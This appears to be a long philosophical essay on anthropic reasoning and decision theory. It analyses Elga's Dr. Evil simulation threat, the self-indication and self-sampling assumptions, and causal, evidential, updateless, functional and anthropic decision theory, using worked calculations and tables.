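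Weighing stakes also makes a person vulnerable to simulators who claim to own the most. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* recommends acting as if the multiverse were very big, because we can have more impact if it is. The same reasoning leads back to Pascal's mugging, because a promise of 10^30 units would outweigh the possibility of being the original even if the person gave the promise very little credence.

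Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) tries to prevent this with a cap. Each way the world might be gets a weight, rather than a probability, that reflects how much the person cares about it, and nothing that happens there can be worth more than that weight. Matolcsi puts the share of his influence that depends on an existing religion being true at about 1 in 10,000, and a promise of infinite reward cannot raise it. The cap stops extravagant promises from dominating, but simulators in a universe like ours, which he weights heavily, could still offer a sizeable share of that universe. He also admits to making up his figures, and because the weights are personal, two people with the same evidence might answer the same offer differently.

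### Deciding for every copy at once

In 2010, Wei Dai argued that you should consider yourself to be all of your copies, simulated or not, and choose for all of them together, rather than assign probabilities to which one you are. How much each copy counts depends on your preferences. Someone who thinks that the copy in base reality has by far the most important effects will act mostly as if it were the only one.

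This leads to the same conduct as Matolcsi's argument, but it requires neither a credence that one is the original nor a choice between SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the million copies exist and will receive their 10,000 units each, and otherwise there are no copies. Someone who chooses for everyone multiplies the copies' total by 0.01, which gives about 100 million units against the original's billion, so he defies by a margin of 10 to 1. Someone who considers only the effects of his own act gets the same margin under SIA. Under SSA, with a reference class of only himself and his copies, he gets a margin of about 10 million to 1.

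Another reason Dai avoided probabilities here is that the chance of being a copy may depend on the choice it was supposed to inform. If the original chooses badly, the simulations may never exist, for instance because nobody survives to run them.

A commenter complained that this looked like Pascal's Wager, with "I am not simulated" in place of "God exists". The resemblance is limited because Dai's argument, unlike Pascal's, gives no reason to change one's beliefs. A harder case came up later in the same discussion. Suppose a device will reveal at midnight whether you are in a simulation, and you can connect it to a second device that will then give you pleasure if you are simulated and pain if you are not. Your choice has no far-reaching consequences. Even if you choose for all your copies, you must still decide how many copies' pleasure would make up for the original's pain, and Dai's proposal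 leaves that to your preferences.

About fifteen years later, Dai wrote that he had come to give influence through his simulated copies about the same importance as influence in base reality. He gave four reasons:

- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and so more simulations containing him than he had thought.
- Simulators may have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors. They might be curious about aliens, want entertainment or philosophical ideas, or act from altruism. They might also engage in acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate bargain by predicting one another.
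- He has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely if he is in a simulation.
- Civilisation is doing badly, and seems likely to go through the transition to advanced AI without its decision-makers attending to important philosophical and strategic questions. This makes it less worthwhile to try to influence base reality.

His good fortune seems to be evidence about which copy he is, which fits awkwardly with his earlier view. He could restate this evidence as a claim that people as lucky as he is have more simulated copies for each original. The change has modestly affected what he does, mostly by leading him to think and write with possible simulators in mind as an additional audience.

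### Acts that count in every simulation

So far, the original's case has carried the most weight whenever enough of the future depended on him. Tomasik argues that a larger future may add less weight than it seems to, because a civilisation with more computing power can also run more simulations. Most of these would probably be short, since many short simulations take no more computing power than one long one. Efforts to improve the far future then succeed only in base reality, while a good deed with quick results also helps someone in every simulation detailed enough to contain the people or animals it benefits.

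His simplest example has one real Earth and three simulated ones, and the average civilisation's future contains 6.5 times as much conscious experience as the Earth does now. Copies of the same person on all four Earths do the same good deed, so the far future offers only 6.5/4, or about 1.6, times as much to influence as the present. Ignoring the simulations would give a ratio of 6.5.

For realistic cases, let *A* be the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term and *B* the amount in an average civilisation's future. Let *F* be the fraction of that future experience found in detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space. *T* measures how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control, and *D* is a discount for the difficulty of affecting it from here. The value of aiming at the far future, divided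 by the value of aiming at the near term, is then

*TD*/(*A*/*B* + *F*).

Tomasik derives this in two ways. One uses SSA and counts only the effects of a single person's act. The other adds up the effects of all the copies' acts, an approach inspired by Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory.

If nobody runs such simulations, *F* is 0 and the ratio grows in proportion to *B*. With *T* at 10^4, *D* at 10^−3 and *A*/*B* at 10^−30, the far future matters 10^31 times as much. Tomasik's sample value of one in a million for *F* reduces the ratio to 10^7. The ratio can't exceed *TD*/*F* however large *B* becomes, because the number of simulated Earths grows with the size of the future.

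Tomasik acknowledges that a ratio of ten million to one still strongly favours the far future. He also thinks that *F* could be close to 1 or below 10^−15. With his values for *T* and *D*, that range gives ratios from about 10 to 10^16, so the ratio favours the far future even if civilisations devote nearly everything to these simulations. The result would reverse only if we were also worse at influencing the far future than he assumes, or if experiences there mattered less.

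People in simulations might still affect the far future by teaching their simulators something. Tomasik considers this a weak objection. Anyone who wanted to learn about the universe would do better to build artificial scientists than to simulate a planet of primates. One simulation among many adds little information, and the simulators may have goals we wouldn't want to advance. Long simulations are a more serious possibility, but a civilisation's computing power limits how much experience it can simulate. So the simulated futures should be smaller in total than the real ones, unless simulators find us unusually interesting.

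A person who receives a threat therefore can't dismiss it just because the original might affect an astronomically large future. He must also consider how many copies such a future would make possible and what each copy could lose.

### Whose fate the reader cares about

Matolcsi and Tomasik write mainly for people who want to improve the world. A footnote to *Probabilities are not the right concept* says that the theory "kind of goes haywire" without the assumption that improving the world is one's only goal. Dr. Evil is selfish, so his stakes need a separate calculation.

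The table shows the value of refusing for three versions of him, each certain that the copies exist. The first cares only about his own experience, and the second cares equally about himself and every copy. Both value carrying out the plan at 10 and torture at −100, as before. The third wants the Earth gone whether or not he lives to enjoy it, and values that at a billion. He counts each person's torture as −100. The value shown is an expected value for the first version and a total over everyone for the other two.

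| What he cares about | One copy | A million copies | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own experience | −45 | About −100 | Surrender |
| Himself and all his copies | −90 | About −100 million | Surrender |
| The state of the world | About 1 billion | 900 million | Carry on |

The man who cares about the state of the world should surrender only if the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) can torture more than ten million copies, or can do something worse to fewer. If he did not care about torture, no number of copies would change his choice, because a copy in a laboratory has no effect on whether the Earth survives. The selfish man lacks this protection because he wants to avoid pain, and a copy's choice affects the copy's own pain as much as the original's choice affects the original's pleasure.

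A benevolent person has less protection than the fanatic, because someone who cares about everyone's suffering also cares about suffering in a simulation. A threatener can therefore raise the stakes by making more copies suffer.

For someone who cares about his copies, the best choice can depend on whether identical experiences add up. Matolcsi illustrates this with Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails. At each waking she chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece with probability *x*, decided by a random number generator. If two identical pieces are twice as good as one, the options are equally good when *x* is 1/3. If eating the second adds nothing, only the chance of getting at least one piece matters. That chance is 1/2 if she always chooses heads, and *x*/2 + (1 − (1 − *x*)²)/2 if she always chooses the generator. These are equal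 when *x* is about 0.382. Matolcsi thinks the second piece adds something, but less than the first, which puts Beauty's break-even *x* between 1/3 and 0.382.

A Dr. Evil who counted a million identical tortures as one would value refusing at −90 instead of −100 million. He would still surrender, but the PDF would have to threaten a worse torture to increase the pressure, because adding copies would no longer work. Tomasik rejects this way of counting, using an argument from Nick Bostrom. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably already occurs somewhere, so if duplicates didn't count, nobody could cause or prevent any experience. Tomasik adds that simulations would probably differ in small details, so their inhabitants might not be exact duplicates.

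Matolcsi doubts that the selfish man's goal is coherent. He imagines that simulators split off many branches of a person for an hour, merge one back into a larger simulation and end the rest. He thinks a person in a branch that ends need not mind, because the one who continues is also him and has only lost an hour's memories, as he might after a drunken party. Matolcsi considers it incoherent in such cases to care about "this me" and not the other copies. He suggests that a selfish person might do best to help humanity keep control of its future, bargain for a share of the wealth, and perhaps spend some of it on happy simulations of his earlier self.

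The objection is persuasive when a branch that ends has a near-identical continuation elsewhere. It is weaker for Dr. Evil, whose branches never merge. Ten minutes after the message, one man may be in agony while the other is safe on the moon, and it seems to make sense for someone reading the message to hope that he is not the one who will suffer. Selfish people who think they are probably simulated may have other reasons to change their plans. Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, points out that someone whose simulation will end early has less reason to save for retirement.

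Matolcsi considers one form of selfishness coherent and compares it to extreme nationalism. You care about everyone, but more about those who resemble you, and therefore a great deal about your own copies. If Dr. Evil replaced his simple selfishness with this, he would weigh Dup's pain as heavily as his own and have even more reason to surrender.

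## What causal and evidential decision theory recommend

If Dr. Evil cares about Dup as much as he cares about himself, he will want to spare Dup the torture. But if he is sure that he is on the moon, causal decision theory (CDT) gives him no reason to surrender for Dup's sake, because nothing he does there can affect what happens in the laboratory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does give him a reason, because if he refused to surrender, he would learn that Dup refuses too.

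The table gives the worth of refusing, compared with surrendering, when the plan is worth 10 and the torture −100.

| | Credence of 1/2 that he is Dup | Sure that he is the original |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, cares only about himself | −45, surrender | 10, refuse |
| CDT, cares equally about both | −45, surrender | 10, refuse |
| EDT, cares only about himself | −45, surrender | 10, refuse |
| EDT, cares equally about both | −90, surrender | −90, surrender |

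In the right-hand column, both men are sure they are the original, and Dup is wrong. If Dup knew he was the duplicate, he would have an obvious reason to surrender, and the two men might then act differently.

CDT and EDT give different advice only to a man who cares about Dup and is sure that he isn't Dup. Under CDT, he refuses because refusing raises the total for the two of them by 10 whatever Dup does. The total rises from 0 to 10 if Dup surrenders, and from −100 to −90 if Dup refuses. He can predict that Dup will reason identically and be tortured, but he thinks his own surrender wouldn't prevent it. Under EDT, he compares the two outcomes he thinks possible, −90 if both refuse and 0 if both surrender, and he surrenders.

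The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a similar dilemma that involves no threat. You and your clone each have a box. Opening yours improves your expected payoff whatever the clone does, but you can each expect to lose 10 if you both open your boxes, and you lose nothing if neither of you does. CDT recommends opening the box, and EDT recommends leaving it shut.

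### How doubt takes the place of influence

The caring follower of CDT has a credence of 1/2 that he is Dup, so he also surrenders. If he is the man in the laboratory, refusing would cause torture.

If *N* copies certainly exist and he divides his credence evenly among all *N* + 1 readers, refusing is worth (10 − 100*N*)/(*N* + 1) under CDT. Under EDT, if he cares about everyone equally, it is worth 10 − 100*N*, because his act is evidence of what all of them do. The second figure is *N* + 1 times the first, so the two theories recommend the same choice. This agreement depends entirely on his uncertainty about which reader he is, and a follower of CDT who is sure of being the original goes back to refusing.

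### One box for a simulated chooser

CDT normally recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the same uncertainty can lead a follower of CDT to take only the closed box. If the predictor forecasts the choice by simulating the chooser, the person looking at the boxes may be the simulation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace this idea to several earlier writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. A simulated chooser who takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in it. A real chooser who takes one box gives up the thousand dollars in the other. With a credence of one half in each possibility, taking one box is better by

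0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Any credence above 1 in 1,001 that one is the simulation would be enough.

This works only if the simulated chooser cares about the real chooser's money. Suppose instead that each cares only about money he will spend himself, and that the predictor ends the simulation after the choice. Then the simulated chooser gains nothing either way, and the real one gains a thousand dollars by taking both boxes. A selfish follower of CDT therefore takes both, even if he is unsure which chooser he is. He would still surrender to the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), because it tortures the copy, and he might be that copy.

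The predictor must also work by simulation. A psychologist who predicts your choice from a questionnaire doesn't create anyone you might be. Cooper and colleagues suggest you should perhaps identify even with a mere prediction, if you believe it will match your act exactly. This seems a large step beyond Elga's argument. Dr. Evil has to take seriously the possibility that he is Dup because Dup has the same experiences, and a prediction need not involve any experiences.

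If the predictor is less reliable, the rule for dividing credence starts to affect the figures. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it simulates the chooser and fills the closed box only if the simulation takes one box. On heads it decides at random. The predictor is therefore right 75 per cent of the time. Evaluated before the game starts, a policy of taking one box is worth $499,000 more on average than taking both.

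As with the wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem, tails produces two choosers and heads only one. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, and the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with only the choosers in the reference class, gives 1/4. CDT recommends one box under both. Under SIA, the advantage of taking one box is $332,667, which is the policy's expected advantage before the game, $499,000, divided by the average number of choosers, 1.5. Under SSA, it is $249,250, which has no such relation to the $499,000.

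Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, CDT combined with SIA always permits the policy that was best in advance if things depend on your choice only through exact copies of you. Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases where other people's behaviour depends smoothly enough on yours, whether or not anyone runs a simulation. They also show that where the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable way of assigning credence makes CDT permit the best policy in every case.

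Even where the result holds, CDT may also permit bad policies. In one example, Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate with her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first time. Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea therefore assigns a credence of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. CDT permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, the best policy. It also permits a probability of about 0.36, the worst policy, and never cooperating. If she expects every other simulation to defect, changing her own choice would not change the majority, so she has no reason to cooperate.

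### Counting the copies twice

Uncertainty about how many copies exist creates a new problem. Suppose that a stranger claims to have made 999 copies of Dr. Evil, and that the prior chance that he has done so is 1 in 100,000. Dr. Evil cares equally about everyone who reads the message. If every reader refuses, the original gains 10 whether or not the copies exist, and the copies lose 99,900 between them if they do. Judged by the prior, refusal is worth

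10 − 0.00001 × 99,900 = 9.001.

To check this, suppose that one of 100,000 such messages is genuine. If every reader refuses, the originals together gain a million units and the 999 copies together lose 99,900, so a policy of refusing is clearly better for the group.

Now suppose that Dr. Evil follows EDT and SIA. SIA multiplies the weight of the genuine threat by 1,000, which raises his credence that it is genuine to about 0.0099. Under EDT, he then takes his refusal as evidence that all 999 copies refuse and are tortured:

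0.0099 × (10 − 99,900) + 0.9901 × 10 ≈ −979,

using unrounded credences. He surrenders, and so would the reader of every bluff. The number of copies has entered his calculation twice. It made the threat more credible, and then it multiplied the harm.

The table compares the four combinations of the theories. SSA's reference class here includes only Dr. Evil and his copies, and the last column uses the stranger's original prior of 1 in 100.

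| Worth of refusing | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the prior | 9.0 | −989 |
| EDT with SSA | 9.0 | −989 |
| CDT with SIA | 8.9 | −90 |
| EDT with SIA | −979 | −90,891 |
| CDT with SSA | 10.0 | 8.9 |

EDT with SSA gives exactly the value of the policy. CDT with SIA gives that value divided by the average number of readers, which is about 1.01 for the smaller prior and 10.99 for the larger, so it leads to the same decision. EDT with SIA makes Dr. Evil surrender too readily. CDT with SSA makes him refuse too readily, because it never multiplies by the number of copies. With a prior of 1 in 100, it recommends refusing, which leaves the group 989 worse off on average.

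The double counting also makes enormous threats harder to resist. With 999 copies, double counting lowers the prior at which Dr. Evil surrenders from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 million. For him to keep refusing as the number of copies, *N*, grows, his prior would have to fall in proportion to 1/*N*² instead of 1/*N*.

### Which pairings are consistent

Philosophers found the two matching pairings by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) reviews this work, including a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock proposed against people who answer 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he offers a bet that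 costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she considers every bet fair and would accept them all if the terms were slightly better. She then loses about 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, because on tails she buys the losing heads bet twice.

This works if Beauty follows CDT. A follower of EDT reasons at each waking that if she buys the bet, she loses 20 on tails, because she buys it on both days, and gains only 10 on heads. She declines, although her credence in heads is also 1/2. Briggs proved in 2010 that no Dutch book works against followers of CDT who answer 1/3 or followers of EDT who answer 1/2, in this case or in variants where Beauty has the same information at every waking.

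Conitzer explains that CDT with the answer of 1/3 and EDT with the answer of 1/2 both multiply a world's prior by the number of wakings in it and by what each bet pays there. The number of wakings enters through the credence in the CDT pairing, and through the assumption that Beauty makes the same bet every time in the EDT pairing. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) treat both pairings as natural solution concepts for games in which a player forgets earlier moves.

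Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, also finds that EDT with SSA generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with SIA. He concludes that nobody could infer Beauty's credences or decision theory from her decisions alone. But he notes that the betting arguments make an assumption about how much the copies value one another. Beauty bets with the same money each time she wakes, so a loss on Tuesday matters to her on Monday.

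Dr. Evil and his copies in Elga's story need not share anything. If he is selfish and the stranger's prior is 1 in 100, refusing is worth 8.9 under EDT with SSA and −90 under CDT with SIA. The two consistent pairings therefore recommend opposite choices to him. He can't use a Dutch book to decide between them, because no single person bears all the losses, so he has to choose between SSA and SIA on other grounds.

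A follower of EDT who cares about his copies double counts again if he uses SSA with a wide reference class. If the class includes the eight billion people on Earth, refusing is again worth about −979 to him.

Philosophers still disagree about Beauty's credences, so we can't yet settle those first and then pick the decision theory that goes with them. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues against David Lewis's answer of 1/2 using only principles that Lewis's followers accept. If Beauty has dreams, her credence in heads is 1/2 while she is dreaming, and it falls below 1/2 when she learns that someone has woken her that day. With two further assumptions, Ackermans derives the answer of 1/3. Even if this refutes Lewis's view, EDT can be combined with double halving, as Tewolde and colleagues do. Under double halving, Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 after she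 learns that it is Monday, whereas Lewis would have her raise it to 2/3.

### When the copies are alike but not identical

Conitzer also constructs a Dutch book that works against followers of EDT whichever answer they give. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and in two of them the second coin landed on "opposite". Both camps should agree on this, because each possibility includes exactly one white waking.

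Before the experiment, Beauty can buy a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin landed on grey. At each waking in a white or black room, she can buy one that costs 24 and pays 33 if it landed on "opposite". Buying every bet loses 2 however the coins land. If she follows CDT, she declines the later bet, because it costs 24 and has an expected payout of 22. If she follows EDT, she takes her purchase in the white room as evidence that she also buys in the black one, and the bet looks worth

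2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

Her mistake comes from a biased selection of cases. Seeing white rules out the world in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, which is the only world where buying in a black room loses money. She still counts the black-room winnings from the other worlds. Conitzer gets the same result with two similar women who share a bank account and wake in separate rooms, so it doesn't depend on memory loss.

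This matters for Dr. Evil because real copies might differ in small ways. Suppose each reader finds a random seven-digit number on his wall. If Dr. Evil discards every possible world in which nobody sees his number, a genuine threat becomes nearly a thousand times more credible, as it did under Neal's rule when the copies' experiences varied. But he still expects readers with other numbers to decide as he does, so under EDT he still counts all 999 tortures. The value of refusing therefore falls from about 9 to about −979, even though the number has nothing to do with the threat.

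He could avoid this by using SSA with a reference class of all the message's readers, however many there are. Conitzer considers a similar repair for Beauty, which would include the white and black wakings in the class and leave out the grey one. He finds this hard to justify without appealing to the bets Beauty is offered, and hard to accept that her credences should depend on those bets. He also thinks that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one, just as we expect someone who is kind to a person on her left to be kind to people on her right.

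A commenter on the post *EDT with updating double counts* sees Conitzer's result as a reason not to combine EDT with any updating on empirical evidence. Dr. Evil would then use the prior to evaluate refusal and get 9, whatever number he saw. This would remove the double counting, but it abandons the ordinary practice of learning something and then deciding, and brings EDT close to updateless decision theory.

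### When either theory would refuse

The break-even credence is 1/11 for a selfish follower of CDT or EDT, and for a follower of CDT who cares about every copy. A follower of EDT who uses SSA and cares about every copy refuses if the expected number of copies is below 0.1.

He might also refuse if he thought the copies were poor guides to his own behaviour. Suppose he is sure that he is the original and that one copy exists, and that refusing would raise his probability that the copy refuses by *d*. Refusing is then worth 10 − 100*d*, so he refuses if *d* is below 10 percentage points. For an exact duplicate, *d* is close to 100 percentage points.

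A badly designed threat could also fail against a selfish follower of CDT. Suppose the PDF makes two copies and will torture both unless both surrender. The reader has a credence of 2/3 that he is a copy. If he expects the other copy to refuse, he thinks that surrendering would not save him from torture, so refusing is better by 10/3, the value of his one-in-three chance of carrying out the plan. If he expects the other copy to surrender, refusing is worse by about 63. CDT therefore permits the readers to do whichever they expect one another to do. Under EDT each reader surrenders, because his own surrender is evidence that the other copy surrenders too.

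Neither theory lets him refuse on the ground that people who yield attract threats. Under CDT, surrendering can't have caused the PDF to build Dup, because it had already done so by the time he read the message. Under EDT, refusing is no evidence that he avoided the threat, because his credence that he received the message is 1 whatever he does next. Refusing can only suggest that the PDF misjudged him, if it made any forecast at all.

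Later threats are different, because surrendering now might cause them. If surrendering would lead later threateners to inflict a loss of *L* on the original, a selfish reader with a credence of 1/2 should refuse when *L* is above 90. Both theories count this loss like any other consequence. The prospect of later threats gives him no reason to refuse if nobody will hear of his surrender or if no one else could make such a threat.

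He can do more before the message arrives. If the PDF inspects battlestations and doesn't threaten people who can't surrender, a follower of CDT should weld his controls in place to keep the message from coming. But Cooper and colleagues point out that if Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the chooser's DNA at birth, CDT still recommends taking both boxes at any later point in the chooser's life. Similarly, if the PDF picks its targets from old brain scans, welding the controls today can't prevent the message. A follower of EDT may still have a reason to weld them, since doing so could be evidence that his scan showed a man who would never yield.

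A selfish Dr. Evil has a reason to weld the controls even if the PDF would threaten him regardless. Before the message comes, he is sure that he is the original, so he expects to gain 10 and doesn't care that the weld will condemn Dup. Once he has read the message and thinks he may be Dup, he will want to undo the weld. Armstrong assumes in his theory that people can commit themselves to later decisions, except when the later person has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. The second exception applies here, because Dr. Evil at first wants the best for the man on the moon, but after the message he wants the best for whichever man he turns out to be.

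## Choosing a policy in advance: updateless and functional decision theory

Dr. Evil would not need to weld his controls if he followed one of three related theories. Under each, he answers the message as he would have chosen to before it arrived, when he could still compare being someone who yields with being someone who refuses. Whether refusing is the better policy depends on who sends such messages and how well they predict the answer.

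### Updateless decision theory

Vladimir Nesov described the standard test case, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009. Omega, an imaginary and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. You learn that the coin landed heads. Paying now gains you nothing, so followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) keep their money, unless they suspect they are inside Omega's simulation. Before the toss, however, they would all have wanted to be people who pay.

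Wei Dai proposed a theory that pays in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, before updateless decision theory (UDT) had its name. Dai takes the position of a computer program that knows its own source code, *S*. The world is a larger program that runs *S* at certain points. When *S* receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, it considers each possible output *Y* and works out how the worlds it cares about would run if it returned *Y*. It then returns the output with the highest value of

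Σ *P*_Y(*E*) × *U*(*E*).

Here *E* is a full account of how all those worlds run, *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values that account, and *P*_Y(*E*) is its probability supposing the output is *Y*.

Under this rule, an observation never excludes the other worlds from the calculation. Suppose you start with $100. If your policy is to pay on heads, you end with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If your policy is to refuse, you end with $100 either way. You still count the tails outcome after seeing heads, because what Omega does on tails depends on whether you would pay on heads.

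An agent using UDT can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white ones. After one red ball, the best prediction is a 4/9 chance of red, the same as under ordinary updating. The two approaches agree because what the agent predicts after a red ball has no effect on its score in the worlds where the first ball was white. They differ when someone in another world is predicting what the agent would do in this one.

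LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains a flaw in the theory that Dai later fixed. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that chooses its response to each observation separately might take the $10 if it expects its other self to do so. The revised theory, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior beliefs and follows it, so it always takes the $20.

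The entry also shows how the theories differ over when to agree to pay Omega. A follower of CDT would commit to paying only before the scan, as in the case of threateners who rely on old brain scans. A follower of EDT would still agree after the scan and would change his mind only on seeing heads. A follower of UDT pays at every stage without needing to commit in advance.

### Functional decision theory

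Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the Earth both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine the sum being something other than 7336 and only one calculator showing the new answer. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call this relation subjunctive dependence, which holds between two systems when their behaviour depends on the same mathematical function. It holds between Dr. Evil and Dup, and also between Dr. Evil and the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) if the PDF forecasts his answer by working through his reasoning.

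Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should treat its decision as the output of such a function. FDT's rule differs from the two older ones in what the agent supposes.

| Theory | Choose the act *a* that maximises |
|---|---|
| EDT | E(*V* given Act = *a* and observation = *x*) |
| CDT | E(*V* given do(Act = *a*) and observation = *x*) |
| FDT | E(*V* given do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)) |

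*V* is the value of the outcome and E its expected amount. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone. CDT sets the agent's physical act. FDT sets the output of the agent's decision procedure, given its beliefs *P*, a graph *G* of what depends on what, and the observation *x*. FDT uses the observation only to select which output to set. A follower of FDT who imagines refusing the PDF may therefore imagine a world in which the PDF foresaw the refusal and sent no message, even while he is holding the message.

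Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which makes it close to UDT 1.1. The remaining difference is in how they model a different choice. According to LessWrong, Dai treats the choice as evidence, as EDT does, while FDT uses surgical interventions, as CDT does.

Both theories disagree with EDT in a case called XOR blackmail. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor then sends you a letter, explaining that she sent it because either the rumour is false and you will pay her $1,000, or the rumour is true and you won't. A follower of EDT pays, since paying is now evidence that the house is sound. A follower of FDT refuses, because the termites don't depend on anyone's decision procedure. A follower of UDT also refuses, because a policy of paying, judged in advance, doesn't change the chance of termites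 and loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

### Deciding without a credence that one is the copy

Armstrong describes his anthropic decision theory as a version of UDT and FDT for puzzles about self-location. It assigns no probability to your being the copy, because Armstrong thinks the usual grounds for assigning probabilities fail in these puzzles. If Sleeping Beauty guesses how the coin landed each time she wakes, her success rate depends on whether one counts guesses or runs of the experiment, and the setup doesn't determine which to count. He therefore uses only the probability an outsider would give each possible world, the fact that certain agents decide alike, and what those agents want.

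Armstrong describes which agents decide alike using a linking, which he defines as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. If two identical prisoners each believe that they will make the same choice, they reason alike from that belief and do make the same choice. If each believes that they will make opposite choices, they still reason alike and choose the same thing, so the belief is false. An agent who follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the outsider's probabilities.

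The agents need not be identical. If each reader of the stranger's message finds a different number on his wall, the number doesn't affect what he wants, so the belief that all readers will answer alike is still self-confirming. Dr. Evil can count each reader's outcome once and keep the prior probability of a genuine threat unchanged, which avoids the double counting that troubled followers of EDT.

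What he should do then depends on whom he cares about. Armstrong considers five kinds of preference. Agents who serve a cause, want the greatest total welfare, or care about one particular body act as though they accepted the self-indication assumption (SIA). Agents who want the highest average welfare or are psychologically selfish act as though they accepted the self-sampling assumption (SSA). A psychologically selfish man cares about whoever has his mind if there is only one such person, and only about himself if there are several. The table applies four of these preferences to the stranger who claims 999 copies and has a 1 per cent chance of telling the truth.

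| What the reader wants | Worth of a policy of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The highest total for all readers | −989 | Surrender |
| The highest average for all readers | 8.9 | Refuse |
| His own good, in the psychological sense | 8.9 | Refuse |
| The good of one particular body | −0.99 | Surrender |

The last figure is a thousandth of the first because it averages over the thousand bodies that might be reading the message, almost none of which exist if the stranger is bluffing.

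This approach resolves some older puzzles. The presumptuous philosopher's bets now reflect ordinary preferences rather than certainty that the universe is crowded. If she is selfish, she bets at even odds. If she wants the greatest total welfare, she bets on the crowded universe at a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion people like her win the same bet there. The arbitrary choice of a reference class becomes a choice of whose welfare to average. Someone who maximizes the average welfare of everyone on Earth behaves almost as SIA recommends.

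In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asks where preferences come from if different views about self-location are really different preferences. The method doesn't answer this. Dr. Evil may not know whether his selfishness is psychological or physical, and under this method his decision to surrender depends on which it is. Armstrong himself concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

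### When refusal is the better policy

Suppose that Dr. Evil might meet two kinds of threatener. Responsive threateners threaten only people they predict will yield. Unconditional threateners threaten people regardless of what they predict, and punish anyone who refuses. Let *r* and *s* be the frequencies of the two kinds, *C* the loss from yielding, and *H* the total harm to copies when he refuses. Assume for now that responsive threateners never make mistakes.

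If his policy is to yield, both kinds threaten him and he loses *C* each time, or *C*(*r* + *s*) in all. If his policy is to refuse, the responsive ones leave him alone and the unconditional ones carry out their threats, so the loss is *Hs*. Refusing is better when *Hs* is less than *C*(*r* + *s*), which is to say when

*s*/(*r* + *s*) < *C*/*H*.

Dr. Evil's plan is worth 10 and the torture is worth −100, so he should refuse if fewer than 10 per cent of threateners are unconditional. This threshold is a share of threateners, and it comes from comparing the copy's whole loss with the original's whole gain. The earlier break-even figure of 1/11 was one man's credence that he was the copy.

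The limit falls as the threatener adds copies.

| Copies | Total harm *H* | Refuse if the unconditional share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 999 | 99,900 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 100 million | 0.00001% |

Naming more copies therefore puts pressure on a follower of UDT too, unless threateners who would really punish that many become rarer at the same rate. A reader who cares about average welfare is better protected. His limit is 2/11 with a single copy and never falls below 1/11, because no number of copies can make the average worse than −100.

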